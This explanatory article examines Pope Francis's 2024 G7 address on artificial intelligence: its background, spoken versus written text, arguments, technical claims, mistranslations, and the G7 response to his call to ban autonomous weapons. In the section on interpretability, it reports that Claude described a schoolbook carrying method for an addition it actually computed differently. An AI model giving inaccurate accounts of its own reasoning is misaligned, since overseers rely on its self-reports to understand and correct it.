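# Pope Francis's address on artificial intelligence to the G7 summit, June 2024

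## How the pope came to speak at the G7

On 14 June 2024 Pope Francis became the first pope to take part in a Group of Seven (G7) summit. He spoke to the leaders about artificial intelligence at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Puglia in southern Italy. He asked them to leave decisions about human lives to people and to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

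### The G7 and the Holy See

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders meet once a year, and the European Union joins them. The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff, so the country holding the yearly presidency has considerable freedom to set the agenda and choose the guests. At a summit the leaders publish a communiqué, a written statement of what they have agreed, which has political weight but no legal force. Italy held the presidency in 2024.

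Hosts also invite non-members and the heads of international bodies to one part of the summit, the outreach session. Francis spoke at the 2024 session, and the G7's summary of it (G7, 2024) lists ten guest countries (Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Jordan, Kenya, Mauritania, Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) and the heads of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the OECD and the African Development Bank.

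A pope can take part in a summit like the G7 as more than a religious dignitary because he heads the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. International law treats it as a sovereign body, distinct from Vatican City, the tiny state that guarantees its independence. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states, has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 1964, and joins treaties as states do, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it has no economy or army to bargain with. In *Why G7 leaders are turning to a special guest*, Shivaram (2024) quoted Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, who said of the pope that "the only thing he really has is his moral authority".

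### The Vatican's work on AI before the summit

By June 2024 church officials had been talking to technology companies about AI for at least six years. In 2018 Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, gave a speech on AI ethics with a senior Microsoft representative in the audience. The two began to meet regularly, according to techsooper's *How Pope Francis became AI ethicist* (2024), a repost of a Washington Post article. They brought in Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, who wanted to expand the academy's work beyond core subjects such as stem cell research. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles, came out of this group.

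Francis took up the subject in public on 14 November 2019, before a congress on the protection of children online. His immediate concern was the use of algorithms to find and remove illegal and harmful images from the internet. In the Italian text, the Holy See Press Office's *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno "Promoting Digital Child Dignity"* (2019), he appealed to computer engineers to take responsibility for developing algorithms ethically, and called this new field "algor-ethics". Benanti had coined the word in 2018 for a book on rule by algorithm, according to the Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Algorethics at the UN*.

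Francis gave a fuller account on 28 February 2020, in an address to the Pontifical Academy for Life that Paglia read on his behalf. *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2020) defined the aim of algor-ethics as a competent and shared review of how people bring technology into their relations with one another. Francis offered four principles of Catholic social teaching: the dignity of the person, justice, subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the smallest body able to take them) and solidarity. He argued that society could not simply trust the moral sense of researchers and developers, and he wanted intermediate bodies to speak for users and educators. He added that technical tools are not neutral, a point he repeated in Puglia.

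The academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government, then under Giuseppe Conte, became the first signatories of the Rome Call that same day. The document has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They are not legally binding, so a company that signs and then falls short risks embarrassment at most. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined later, and the network equipment company Cisco signed in April 2024, days before the announcement of the pope's trip.

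The Minerva Dialogues, a quieter series of meetings that ran alongside the Rome Call, bring technologists and church officials together in Rome each year. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, took part, according to Religion News Service's *Why Anthropic is helping unveil the pope's new encyclical on AI* (2026), while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had private audiences with Francis. The pope received the participants on 27 March 2023. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), he praised the exchange that scientists, engineers, lawyers and business leaders were having with theologians and church officials. The test he gave them for new technologies, as quoted by Rome Reports, was "the intrinsic dignity of every man and woman".

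Within days of that audience, an AI-generated picture of Francis in a large white puffer coat spread around the world, and many people took it for a photograph. In his message for World Communications Day, dated 24 January 2024, he discussed deepfakes and added in parentheses that he too had been the object of one. He did not mention the picture in his G7 address.

Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, published the previous month, to AI. In it he made the most ambitious proposal of these years, asking the world's governments for a binding international treaty to regulate how AI is developed and used. He warned that without proper regulation, AI could lead to a "technological dictatorship" (White 2024, *National Catholic Reporter*). Winfield and Chan (2024), in *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address G7 summit*, observed that he did not repeat the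 request for a treaty when he addressed the G7 leaders six months later. He told them that politicians must take the lead, but did not specify a legal instrument.

### Meloni's invitation

Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, announced on 26 April 2024 that Francis would come. In her video message, published as the Italian government's *G7* (2024), she said that many people consider AI the greatest anthropological challenge of the time. She argued that no government could face it alone and that leaders needed the best ethical thinking available. She gave the Rome Call and algor-ethics as examples, and said that Italy meant to bring this work to the attention of the other G7 leaders. She also said of the pope, "His presence brings prestige to our nation and to the entire Group of Seven." According to the National Catholic Reporter's *Pope will join G7 discussion on AI*, the Vatican's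 spokesman, Matteo Bruni, confirmed the plan and told reporters that he expected the pope to attend and not just send a message.

Before the invitation, at the UN General Assembly in September 2023, Meloni had already used the Vatican's term "algor-ethics" and called for its practical application. Scaramuzzi (2024), writing in *La Repubblica*, considered the personal rapport between Meloni and Francis important; they had shared a platform in May 2023 at a conference on Italy's low birth rate. He thought the invitation could give Meloni more authority abroad and let Francis raise his alarm directly with powerful people instead of going unheeded. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Shivaram that the Italian government wanted to raise the profile of the Rome Call and win new signatories for it.

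Francis had his own reasons for attending, beyond AI. Bronchitis had kept him from the UN climate conference in Dubai at the end of 2023, and his appeals for peace in Ukraine and the Middle East had not changed the course of either war. A senior Vatican prelate told Agasso (2024), of *La Stampa*, that the pope would use the summit to renew those appeals.

It is less clear how much of this was Benanti's doing. He advised the pope on the ethics of technology and sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. In January 2024 he also took over the Italian government's commission on AI and information, after Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister, resigned from it amid controversy. When the news broke, Harper (2024), in *Pope will attend G7 meeting to discuss AI*, quoted him on the need for a "global and integral approach" to protect human dignity. Benanti therefore held posts with both the Vatican and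 the Italian government while the trip took shape, and much of the vocabulary was his. But Agasso, who reported long-standing contacts between Meloni's office and the Vatican, traced the idea to their shared interest in the Rome Call, and neither he nor Scaramuzzi credited Benanti with proposing it.

AI was already on the G7's agenda before Francis addressed the summit. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the group had launched the Hiroshima process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. Winfield and Chan judged that on regulation Francis was in some ways speaking to people who already agreed with him.

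### The day in Puglia

Francis left the Vatican by helicopter at 10:30 and landed on the sports field at Borgo Egnazia at 12:10, where Meloni met him. The timings come from the Holy See Press Office's final Italian bulletin, *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024). A golf cart took him to a private residence, where his first meetings were with Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, and then with Presidents Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine and Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada.

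The joint session began at 14:55. Francis entered in a wheelchair and greeted the leaders one by one, starting with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission; Javier Milei of Argentina embraced him, as Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2024) reported. The loud chatter in the room stopped when he came in, according to Winfield and Chan. The session covered energy, Africa and the Mediterranean as well as AI. In her opening address, Meloni introduced two keynote speakers, Francis and Mohamed Ould Ghazouani, the president of Mauritania, who chaired the African Union at the time (Meloni, 2024). After the pope finished, she thanked him for being willing to stay and listen to the others and then, as ANSA (2024) reported, asked the press to leave. The leaders discussed his speech behind closed doors, and the only public account of that discussion is the G7's courteous summary.

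An earlier English bulletin, the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), lists ten meetings planned for the day: the four before the session, and six after it with William Ruto of Kenya, Narendra Modi of India, Joe Biden of the United States, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye and Abdelmadjid Tebboune of Algeria. The final bulletin lists nine, leaving out Tebboune, and the Vatican offered no explanation. Nine is therefore the better count of the meetings that took place, though many newspapers printed the planned figure of ten.

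AI seems to have played a small part in these conversations. According to The Catholic Spirit (2024), Lula wrote afterwards that he and the pope had talked about peace, hunger and inequality, and Modi wrote that he had invited Francis to India. Lombardo and Bresolin (2024) reported that Francis repeated in the private meetings, including the one with Biden, that war is always a defeat. The pope left by helicopter at 20:43, eight and a half hours after he had landed.

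### What Francis read aloud

"Here are two versions… a long one and a short one," Francis told the leaders, in the translation in Rome Reports' *Pope denounces use of lethal autonomous weapons*. He said he would read only the short one. Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024) reported that speakers at the session had a time limit and that the full text went into the official record. The Holy See Press Office published both versions in one bulletin: the complete address in eight languages, followed by a working transcript of what he said.

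| Subject | Read aloud | On paper only |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Its promise and its dangers; technology as a sign of human openness to the world | The flint knife and nuclear fusion as tools for good or harm |
| Machines and decisions | Machines choose, people decide; the need for human control | The comparison with practical wisdom in Greek philosophy |
| Autonomous weapons | The whole appeal | Nothing |
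| Control of advanced AI | Nothing | The warning that neither users nor programmers will fully control it |
| How AI works | Nothing | Software that predicts reoffending, chatbots, the limits of algorithms, students' use of generative AI |
| Dignity and shared ethics | No innovation is neutral; support for the Rome Call | The weakening of the Western idea of the person |
| Politics | The danger of rule by technical efficiency; the need for "healthy politics" | The call to make AI a bulwark against that danger |

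Most of the material cut from the spoken address was technical. The leaders heard the moral argument and the appeal about weapons, but they received nearly everything Francis had to say about how AI systems work only in writing.

Press coverage presented parts of the written text as things Francis had said aloud. White reported the passages on flint knives, judges who consult prediction software and students' essays as part of the delivered speech. Catholic News Service attributed the passage on judges to the written text, but near the top of its story it quoted the "bulwark" sentence as something he had said in his address. The reporters had the complete text from the Vatican, which probably explains the errors. Lines quoted from the G7 address today are quite likely to come from parts of the text that Francis did not deliver there.

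Francis also added to his prepared text. He said twice that no innovation is neutral. When he mentioned the mistakes and corruption of politicians, he added "not all of them: some". He recalled an earlier pope's description of politics as the highest form of charity, and he recommended *Lord of the World*, Robert Hugh Benson's 1907 novel about a future in which, as Francis put it, politics has disappeared and everything is uniform. He also misspoke once, and the transcribers noted in brackets that he had said "democratic" where the text warned of the "technocratic paradigm", his term for letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions.

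### Whether he was the first pope at a G7

Meloni called the pope's presence a first in history when she announced it and again when she gave him the floor. In its summary, the G7 thanked Francis for his "unprecedented participation in a G7 Summit" and for an intervention on AI that "enriched and steered the discussion". The claim is correct for attendance in person, since no pope had attended any of the earlier summits, which began at Rambouillet, France, in 1975.

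Popes had lobbied the group by letter for years before Francis addressed it. Benedict XVI wrote to Angela Merkel in December 2006, shortly before Germany took over the presidency of what was then the G8, which included Russia. He pressed her on poverty and debt relief. He also wrote to Silvio Berlusconi before the L'Aquila summit of July 2009. Francis wrote to David Cameron in June 2013, ahead of the summit at Lough Erne in Northern Ireland. Popes had also addressed assemblies of governments before, as Paul VI did at the UN General Assembly in 1965.

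In 2024, for the first time, a pope spoke at the summit in person on a single policy issue. Italy invited him to a session open to non-members, and the Holy See had no part in agreeing the communiqué.

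## What Francis argued, and how his account of AI has held up

In the address, whose full English text the Holy See Press Office published the same day, Francis discusses technology in general, explains how AI works, and then makes a case for political action. His central argument starts from the premise that AI is a tool, but one that can select among options without its user. He holds that deciding involves more than selecting, and that decisions about people's lives belong to people. He also argues that every technology carries the outlook of those who build it, so users cannot secure good results on their own and governments have to create the conditions for them.

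### From tools to politics

Francis began with the religious claim that people made AI with creative abilities that God gave them. He expected benefits such as wider access to knowledge, faster research and relief from exhausting work. He also feared that AI would widen the gaps between rich and poor countries and between social classes. In a footnote, he credited Paul VI with noticing the same mixture of hope and fear in a 1964 speech to the staff of a centre for automated language analysis.

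He then said that people have always dealt with their surroundings through tools, which he called the "techno-human condition". He argued that people make tools because they are open to what lies beyond them, including other people and God. He rejected the view that a deficiency forces humans to invent technology, for which he cited the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen. People are also free to misuse what they make, he said, so talking about technology already means talking about ethics.

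Francis contrasted AI with a knife, which its user fully controls. AI can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow, make choices independently of the person using it, so he called it a tool "sui generis", or of its own kind.

The rest of Francis's argument depends on a distinction between choices and decisions. A machine makes a technical choice among possibilities by applying set criteria or statistical inference, whereas a person can make a decision, which also requires a practical evaluation. Francis connected this with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for the practical wisdom to see what to do in a particular case when no general rule settles it. For example, a bank's program can choose the loan applicant with the lower probability of default, but someone has to decide whether the bank should make an exception for an applicant recovering from a long illness.

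Francis asserted this difference more than he argued for it. He said people can decide "in their hearts", but a sceptic could answer that a capable enough program might weigh the details of a case as well as a judge or doctor. The distinction is easier to defend as one about responsibility. Six months earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Francis (2023) had written that autonomous weapons can never be "morally responsible subjects" and that automated decisions may conceal who is responsible for them. On that view, a person must decide, however well the machine performs, because someone has to answer for the result. The G7 address adds that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes, so better outcomes alone would not justify handing the decision to a machine.

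Francis told the leaders that taking such decisions away from people would "condemn humanity to a future without hope". He asked for a space in which people control what AI programs choose, and immediately applied the principle to autonomous weapons. He did not say how much control is enough. The Italian original in the Holy See Press Office's longer bulletin is somewhat more demanding than the English. It refers to *controllo significativo*, "meaningful control", over the program's process of choosing, which the translators rendered as "proper human control" over the choices. "Meaningful human control" is a standard phrase in diplomacy on autonomous weapons, and the English translation loses that connection.

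In the written text, Francis conceded that neither users nor programmers will fully control whether people put advanced AI to good use. If he was right, the control he wanted requires more than an official approving a program's output. Someone also has to be able to question how the program reached its result and to reject the result.

Later in the address, Francis turned from single decisions to society. He argued that a technology always arranges power, because it enables some people to act and prevents others, and that it includes the worldview of its makers. He accepted that people from different cultures may never agree on one ranking of values, but he thought they could still find shared principles for settling conflicts, and he offered the Rome Call as an example. This is plausible, but principles can conflict too. A company that opens its training data to inspection is more transparent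 but may harm privacy, and it cannot determine from a list containing both principles which one to put first.

Francis's case for politics rests on the danger of the technocratic paradigm, an idea from *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on the environment. Lombardo and Bresolin saw the G7 address as continuing that letter's concerns. Francis argued that AI could strengthen the paradigm because it works with what people can express in numbers and sort into ready-made categories. A welfare office that measures itself by how quickly its software closes cases may stop asking about anything the software has no field for. He thought politics could resist this when it looks to the common good over the long term. He also wanted AI to become a bulwark against the technocratic paradigm, but did not explain how.

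### A tool that is not neutral

Near the start of the address, Francis said that AI is "above all else a tool" and that its benefits or harms will depend on its use. Later he said that "no innovation is neutral". The first remark sounds like the familiar view that a tool is good or bad only because of how people use it, but the second contradicts that view.

Calling AI a tool is consistent with saying that it is not neutral if "tool" means only something that people made for a purpose and that cannot be held responsible for what happens. A tool's design can still favour some people over others. The operator of a face-recognition network may use it to find a lost child or to follow a dissident, but in either case the operator can identify passers-by who cannot identify the operator.

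"Use" then has to include what designers build, what institutions buy and where they install it, as well as what the person at the keyboard does. Francis had put this more clearly in the peace message, where he wrote that an AI system's effect depends on its technical design, the aims of its owners and developers, and the situation in which people use it. He ended the G7 address with a similar division of responsibility, saying that everyone should make good use of AI and that politics should make such use possible.

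A conscientious judge who relies on a skewed risk score can still do harm without misusing it, because the fault lies in the data or the design. Francis's sentence about use is therefore true only in the broad sense of "use", and listeners at the summit had little reason to take it that way. His successor, Leo XIV, later revised the description of AI as a tool.

### The home-confinement example

Francis's most detailed example concerns software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may move to home confinement. The program estimates how likely the prisoner is to offend again. It uses the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, and it may also have access to ethnic origin, education and credit rating.

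Programs of this kind usually draw on the records of earlier prisoners. Each item about a person raises or lowers the score according to how often people with the same feature reoffended, and a score above a cut-off marks the prisoner as high risk. An old minor offence (Francis mentioned an unpaid parking fine) may add very little, but it can still push someone close to the cut-off over it. Ethnic group can have the same effect. Where police patrol one community more heavily than another, its members are arrested more often for the same conduct, and the program then counts those arrests as evidence about the next person from that community. Removing ethnicity from the inputs does not fix this, because education and credit rating often vary with it.

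COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how large such errors can be, although the figures are now a decade old. Angwin, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and followed their records for two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants were labelled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants were labelled low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. COMPAS did not take race as an input, but its questionnaire asked, for instance, whether a parent had ever been in prison.

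Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The two sides were measuring different kinds of fairness, and both had a case. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a new arrest within two years. When those rates differ, an imperfect score cannot both indicate the same chance of reoffending for each group and produce both kinds of error at equal rates in each. Calculation cannot settle which kind of fairness matters more, so someone has to make that judgement, which is a decision in Francis's sense.

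Francis did not address the reply that human judges are biased too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributed about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to discrimination. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of defendants in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. This was a simulation, and real judges might ignore or misuse the algorithm's scores. But if the estimate is even roughly right, leaving these predictions to judges keeps many people in jail unnecessarily.

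Francis also wrote that people are always developing and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. That is too strong as a claim about prediction, since a program can give credit for recent good behaviour and a judge also reasons from the past. He made the point better in his peace message, where he wrote that algorithms must not set aside mercy and forgiveness or remove a person's chance to leave the past behind. This is a claim about what a court owes the prisoner. If a 60% risk score is accurate, four in ten people with that score will not reoffend, and the court cannot tell from the score whether this prisoner is one of them. The judge may not know either, but can choose to take the risk and answer for it. In their final statement, the G7 leaders acknowledged that algorithms predicting reoffending could affect justice systems, according to Winfield and Chan.

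### His technical claims in late 2026

Francis described AI as a chain of algebraic operations and gave a sample rule: if X is greater than Y, multiply them; otherwise divide X by Y. This fairly describes a conventional program, in which a programmer writes each rule, but the leading AI systems already worked differently in 2024.

They are neural networks with many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes *f(Wx + b)*, where *f* is a simple fixed function and *W* and *b* hold adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers design this structure, but training sets the weights, of which a large model has billions. The network predicts, say, the next word of a text, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can translate a letter or write software, although nobody wrote a rule for either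 task.

Francis mentioned "self-learning", so he knew that these systems change as they train. But he used written rules as his model of how AI works, and concluded that it can only examine what people have put into numerical form. A network does turn its input into numbers, but so does a digital recording of a choir, which still preserves the music. A chatbot can discuss grief or forgiveness without anyone having measured them. His conclusion applies much better to the risk-scoring program, which has a fixed list of fields.

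Francis was least accurate about generative AI. He wrote that it "searches big data for information" and "does not develop new analyses or concepts" but repeats those it finds. A language model computes its answer from its weights, without searching its training texts, though many products add a web search. He was more accurate about repetition, since a claim that appears often in the training data is more likely to appear in the output, whether or not it is true.

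Francis's claim that AI produces nothing new was doubtful even when he made it. In December 2023, Google DeepMind reported that FunSearch, a system built around a language model, had found a better solution to a combinatorics problem than any known to mathematicians. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

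On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from an *n* × *n* table of numbers. The determinant can be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, but Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3)) operations for some positive constant *c*. Because the exponent grows with *n*, this number eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, considered the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had mastered before.

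Nine days later Anthropic published a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, which Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, called one of the oldest problems in mathematics. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the formal version of the proof passed three independent checking programs.

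Such proofs do recombine existing mathematics in a loose sense, as a defender of Francis could say, but so do human proofs. And Claude cannot have repeated a counterexample that nobody had found before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), where he credited 372 AI-written papers that OpenAI had released with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians had yet to absorb.

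This mistake weakens the address less than one might expect. Francis was writing about students who let AI compose their essays, and he feared that education would shrink to repeating received notions. Even if the machine's analysis is original, the student who hands it in has not done the analysis. His case for human control does not depend on the claim either, because it rests on responsibility and human dignity.

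Francis's claim that programmers struggle to understand how complex algorithms reach their results has held up better. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. AI's results can now be hard to follow as well. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the formal proof that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models is 17.4 million lines long. Francis expected quantum computers to make AI more opaque, but they had little to do with either problem.

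He also thought it highly likely that AI programs would soon communicate directly with one another to improve their performance. A year after the summit, Anthropic described such a system in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead model splits a question among several others, which search in parallel and report back. On the company's internal test, the system outperformed a single model by 90.2%.

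Francis also foresaw that people would form close and reassuring relationships with chatbots, partly out of a need for stable companionship. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people. The participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. Either way, people do form the attachments Francis described.

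### Translations and misquotations

Francis spoke in Italian, and his best-known phrase has several English versions. He called AI *affascinante e tremendo*, which the official translation renders as "exciting and fearsome". Currier's *Pope Francis is first pontiff to address G7 leaders with AI speech* (2024) reproduces a passage from Axios that has "a fascinating tool and also a terrifying one". The Conservative's *Pope Francis’ Lesson and Challenges on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has "fascinating and tremendous", a poor choice because "tremendous" in English usually means very large or very good.

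The official English translation has its own faults, one of which changes the argument. In Italian, Francis warned that a weak sense of human dignity could be the greatest flaw in the way people develop AI. In the English, that sense of dignity is "most at risk" as AI develops. The Italian describes a weakness in society that leads to trouble with AI, and the English nearly reverses that order. Francis also described technology as a trace of human openness to the beyond, which the translators rendered as a sign of "our orientation towards the future", losing the religious meaning.

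Some phrases that readers may take for the pope's own are journalists' summaries. The warning that AI must never get "the upper hand" over humanity comes from Reuters' *Pope Francis tells G7 that humans must not lose control of AI* (2024), and the one about turning human relations into "mere algorithms" comes from Winfield and Chan. Tulloch's headline for *Pope to G7*, published by the Vatican's own news service, calls AI "neither objective nor neutral", but Francis wrote that about algorithms, in a passage he did not read aloud. Two reports also misdescribed his home-confinement example. White described it as judges using software to determine prison sentences, and Catholic News Service wrote as if a high risk of reoffending were the reason for home confinement, when it would be a reason to refuse it.

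The phrase "technological dictatorship" comes from the fourth section of the peace message, not the G7 address. White gave the right source, but explained the phrase as what might follow if governments fail to regulate AI. Francis made a broader point, that people who try to overcome every limit through technology risk losing control over themselves, and may fall into such a dictatorship as they seek absolute freedom. The proposal for a binding treaty is also absent from the address and comes from the eighth section of the message.

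## The call to ban autonomous weapons and what governments did

Lethal autonomous weapons were the only use of AI that Francis asked the G7 leaders to ban. His request takes up three sentences of the address.

### What Francis asked for

In the Holy See Press Office's English text, Francis asked governments to reconsider the development and use of autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". The first step was a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control", which governments could make before agreeing on any ban. He ended with a general rule: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

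The ban Francis described would cover only the use of autonomous weapons. He wanted states to reconsider developing them, but a state could build and store them without breaking the rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, but several powers kept large stocks, and a treaty against possessing them came only in 1993. Francis gave no timetable for the ban and did not define the weapons it would cover.

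Two existing systems show the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted drone. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper watches video from the aircraft, picks a target and fires, and can call off the attack if a child walks into view. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries has sold since the 1990s, is launched towards an area, where it circles and searches for radar signals. When it detects a signal of the right type, it dives on the source and explodes, without anyone confirming the particular target. It detects only the signal, so it would not register a hospital beside the radar, which a Reaper crew might notice. The Harpy is designed to destroy equipment, but there are usually people near a working radar.

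Governments have argued for years about how to define such weapons. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining them, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. No treaty contains the definition yet, so it is not binding.

The Holy See had held this position for a decade. In May 2014 governments met in Geneva for their first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, the Vatican's representative there, argued that machines could not replace people in decisions over life and death. Francis himself warned in a video message to the UN General Assembly in September 2020 that these weapons would detach war further from human agency. In his peace message for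 January 2024, he asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent" human oversight of weapon systems. In Puglia he made the request in person to heads of government, some of whose armed forces were developing military AI.

### The G7's answer

The G7 leaders published their communiqué on the day Francis spoke, and in it thanked him for his presence and "his contribution". They recognised the need for a "framework for responsible development and use" of military AI and endorsed voluntary declarations. The United States had launched the best known of these in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon, and the communiqué did not contain a ban.

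The G7's separate summary of the outreach session covers jobs, skills, transparency and access to AI in poorer countries, but does not mention weapons.

Winfield and Chan nevertheless wrote for the Associated Press that the leaders' final statement "largely reflected his concerns". That fairly describes its general language about keeping AI centred on people and protecting workers, but it is not evidence of the pope's influence. Officials known as sherpas negotiate most of a G7 communiqué in the months before a summit, and the main AI commitments of 2024 continued older work. For example, the leaders promised a "brand" to help put the group's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers into practice. The statement's reference to algorithms that predict reoffending, which Winfield and Chan also reported, is unlikely to be a reply to the speech, since Francis left that example out when he spoke.

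Francis wanted governments to eventually ban autonomous weapons, while the G7 leaders wanted responsible use. Both positions allow for more human control now, but a government that follows the leaders' position can keep any autonomous weapon whose use it considers responsible.

The war in Ukraine made it harder to persuade the G7 leaders to support a ban. In the same communiqué they promised Ukraine continued military support and help in strengthening its defence industry. Ukraine depends heavily on drones, and Russian jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish its attack alone still works when the link fails, so a country under invasion has a strong reason to want one.

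### The dispute over a ban

The Vatican's main argument for a ban concerns human dignity. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, holds that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and it repeats Francis's appeal from Puglia. A soldier can see that the target is a person and may decide not to fire, while a machine that matches shapes or heat against stored patterns would not hold back for that reason. This argument would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. A sceptic can ask why the law should treat an autonomous drone as a special affront to dignity, when an artillery shell does not recognise its victims either and the gunner may never see them. The best answer is that a person chose where to aim the shell.

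The debate also concerns accountability. Computer Weekly reported that Egypt's representative told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 that algorithms must never fully control decisions to kill or harm people. He wanted states to preserve human responsibility whatever weapon they used. If an autonomous drone destroyed a school bus that it had classified as a troop carrier, it could be hard to say who was responsible, because the commander sent the drone to the area but did not select the bus, and the programmers wrote no rule about buses. Opponents of a ban reply that commanders already answer for launching weapons whose effects they cannot limit. That reply covers a reckless commander, but it is less helpful when the drone had passed all its tests and the commander had good reason to trust it.

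*Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, addresses this difficulty by requiring that decisions be traceable and that people keep control of them. A record of who authorised an attack, and on what information, would give a court something to examine. The record alone would not make anyone responsible, because an officer who approves eighty targets an hour leaves a complete record of approvals without having judged any of the targets.

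Supporters also fear that autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that they make war more viable and so weaken the principle that force must be a last resort. The General Assembly raised the same worry in its 2025 resolution, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), which lists among the risks an arms race, miscalculation, "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The problem is partly old, since missiles and piloted drones already let a government attack without risking its own soldiers. Autonomy lets it do so on a larger scale, because it could deploy ten thousand drones without needing thousands of trained pilots.

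The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is enough. The law of war requires every attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. But states have often added specific bans to these general duties. In 1995 the CCW's members prohibited lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Those lasers were easier to ban because they offered little military advantage, while autonomous weapons may offer a great deal.

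A more serious objection is that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. They do not panic or take revenge, and they can wait longer before shooting because nobody's life depends on firing first. If they did kill fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more deaths. But a guided weapon can hit exactly where it is aimed and still hit the wrong target. Telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or a man surrendering from a man reaching for a weapon, requires an understanding of the situation that is difficult to test outside a war. The Vatican's argument from responsibility would still hold if machines did well in such tests, but its supporters would then have to accept some extra deaths to keep a person in charge.

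Defensive systems need speed, because a warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. Navies have let automatic guns do this for decades. The usual proposal is a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Francis's rule fits this approach fairly well, since a gun that destroys a missile does not choose to take a human life.

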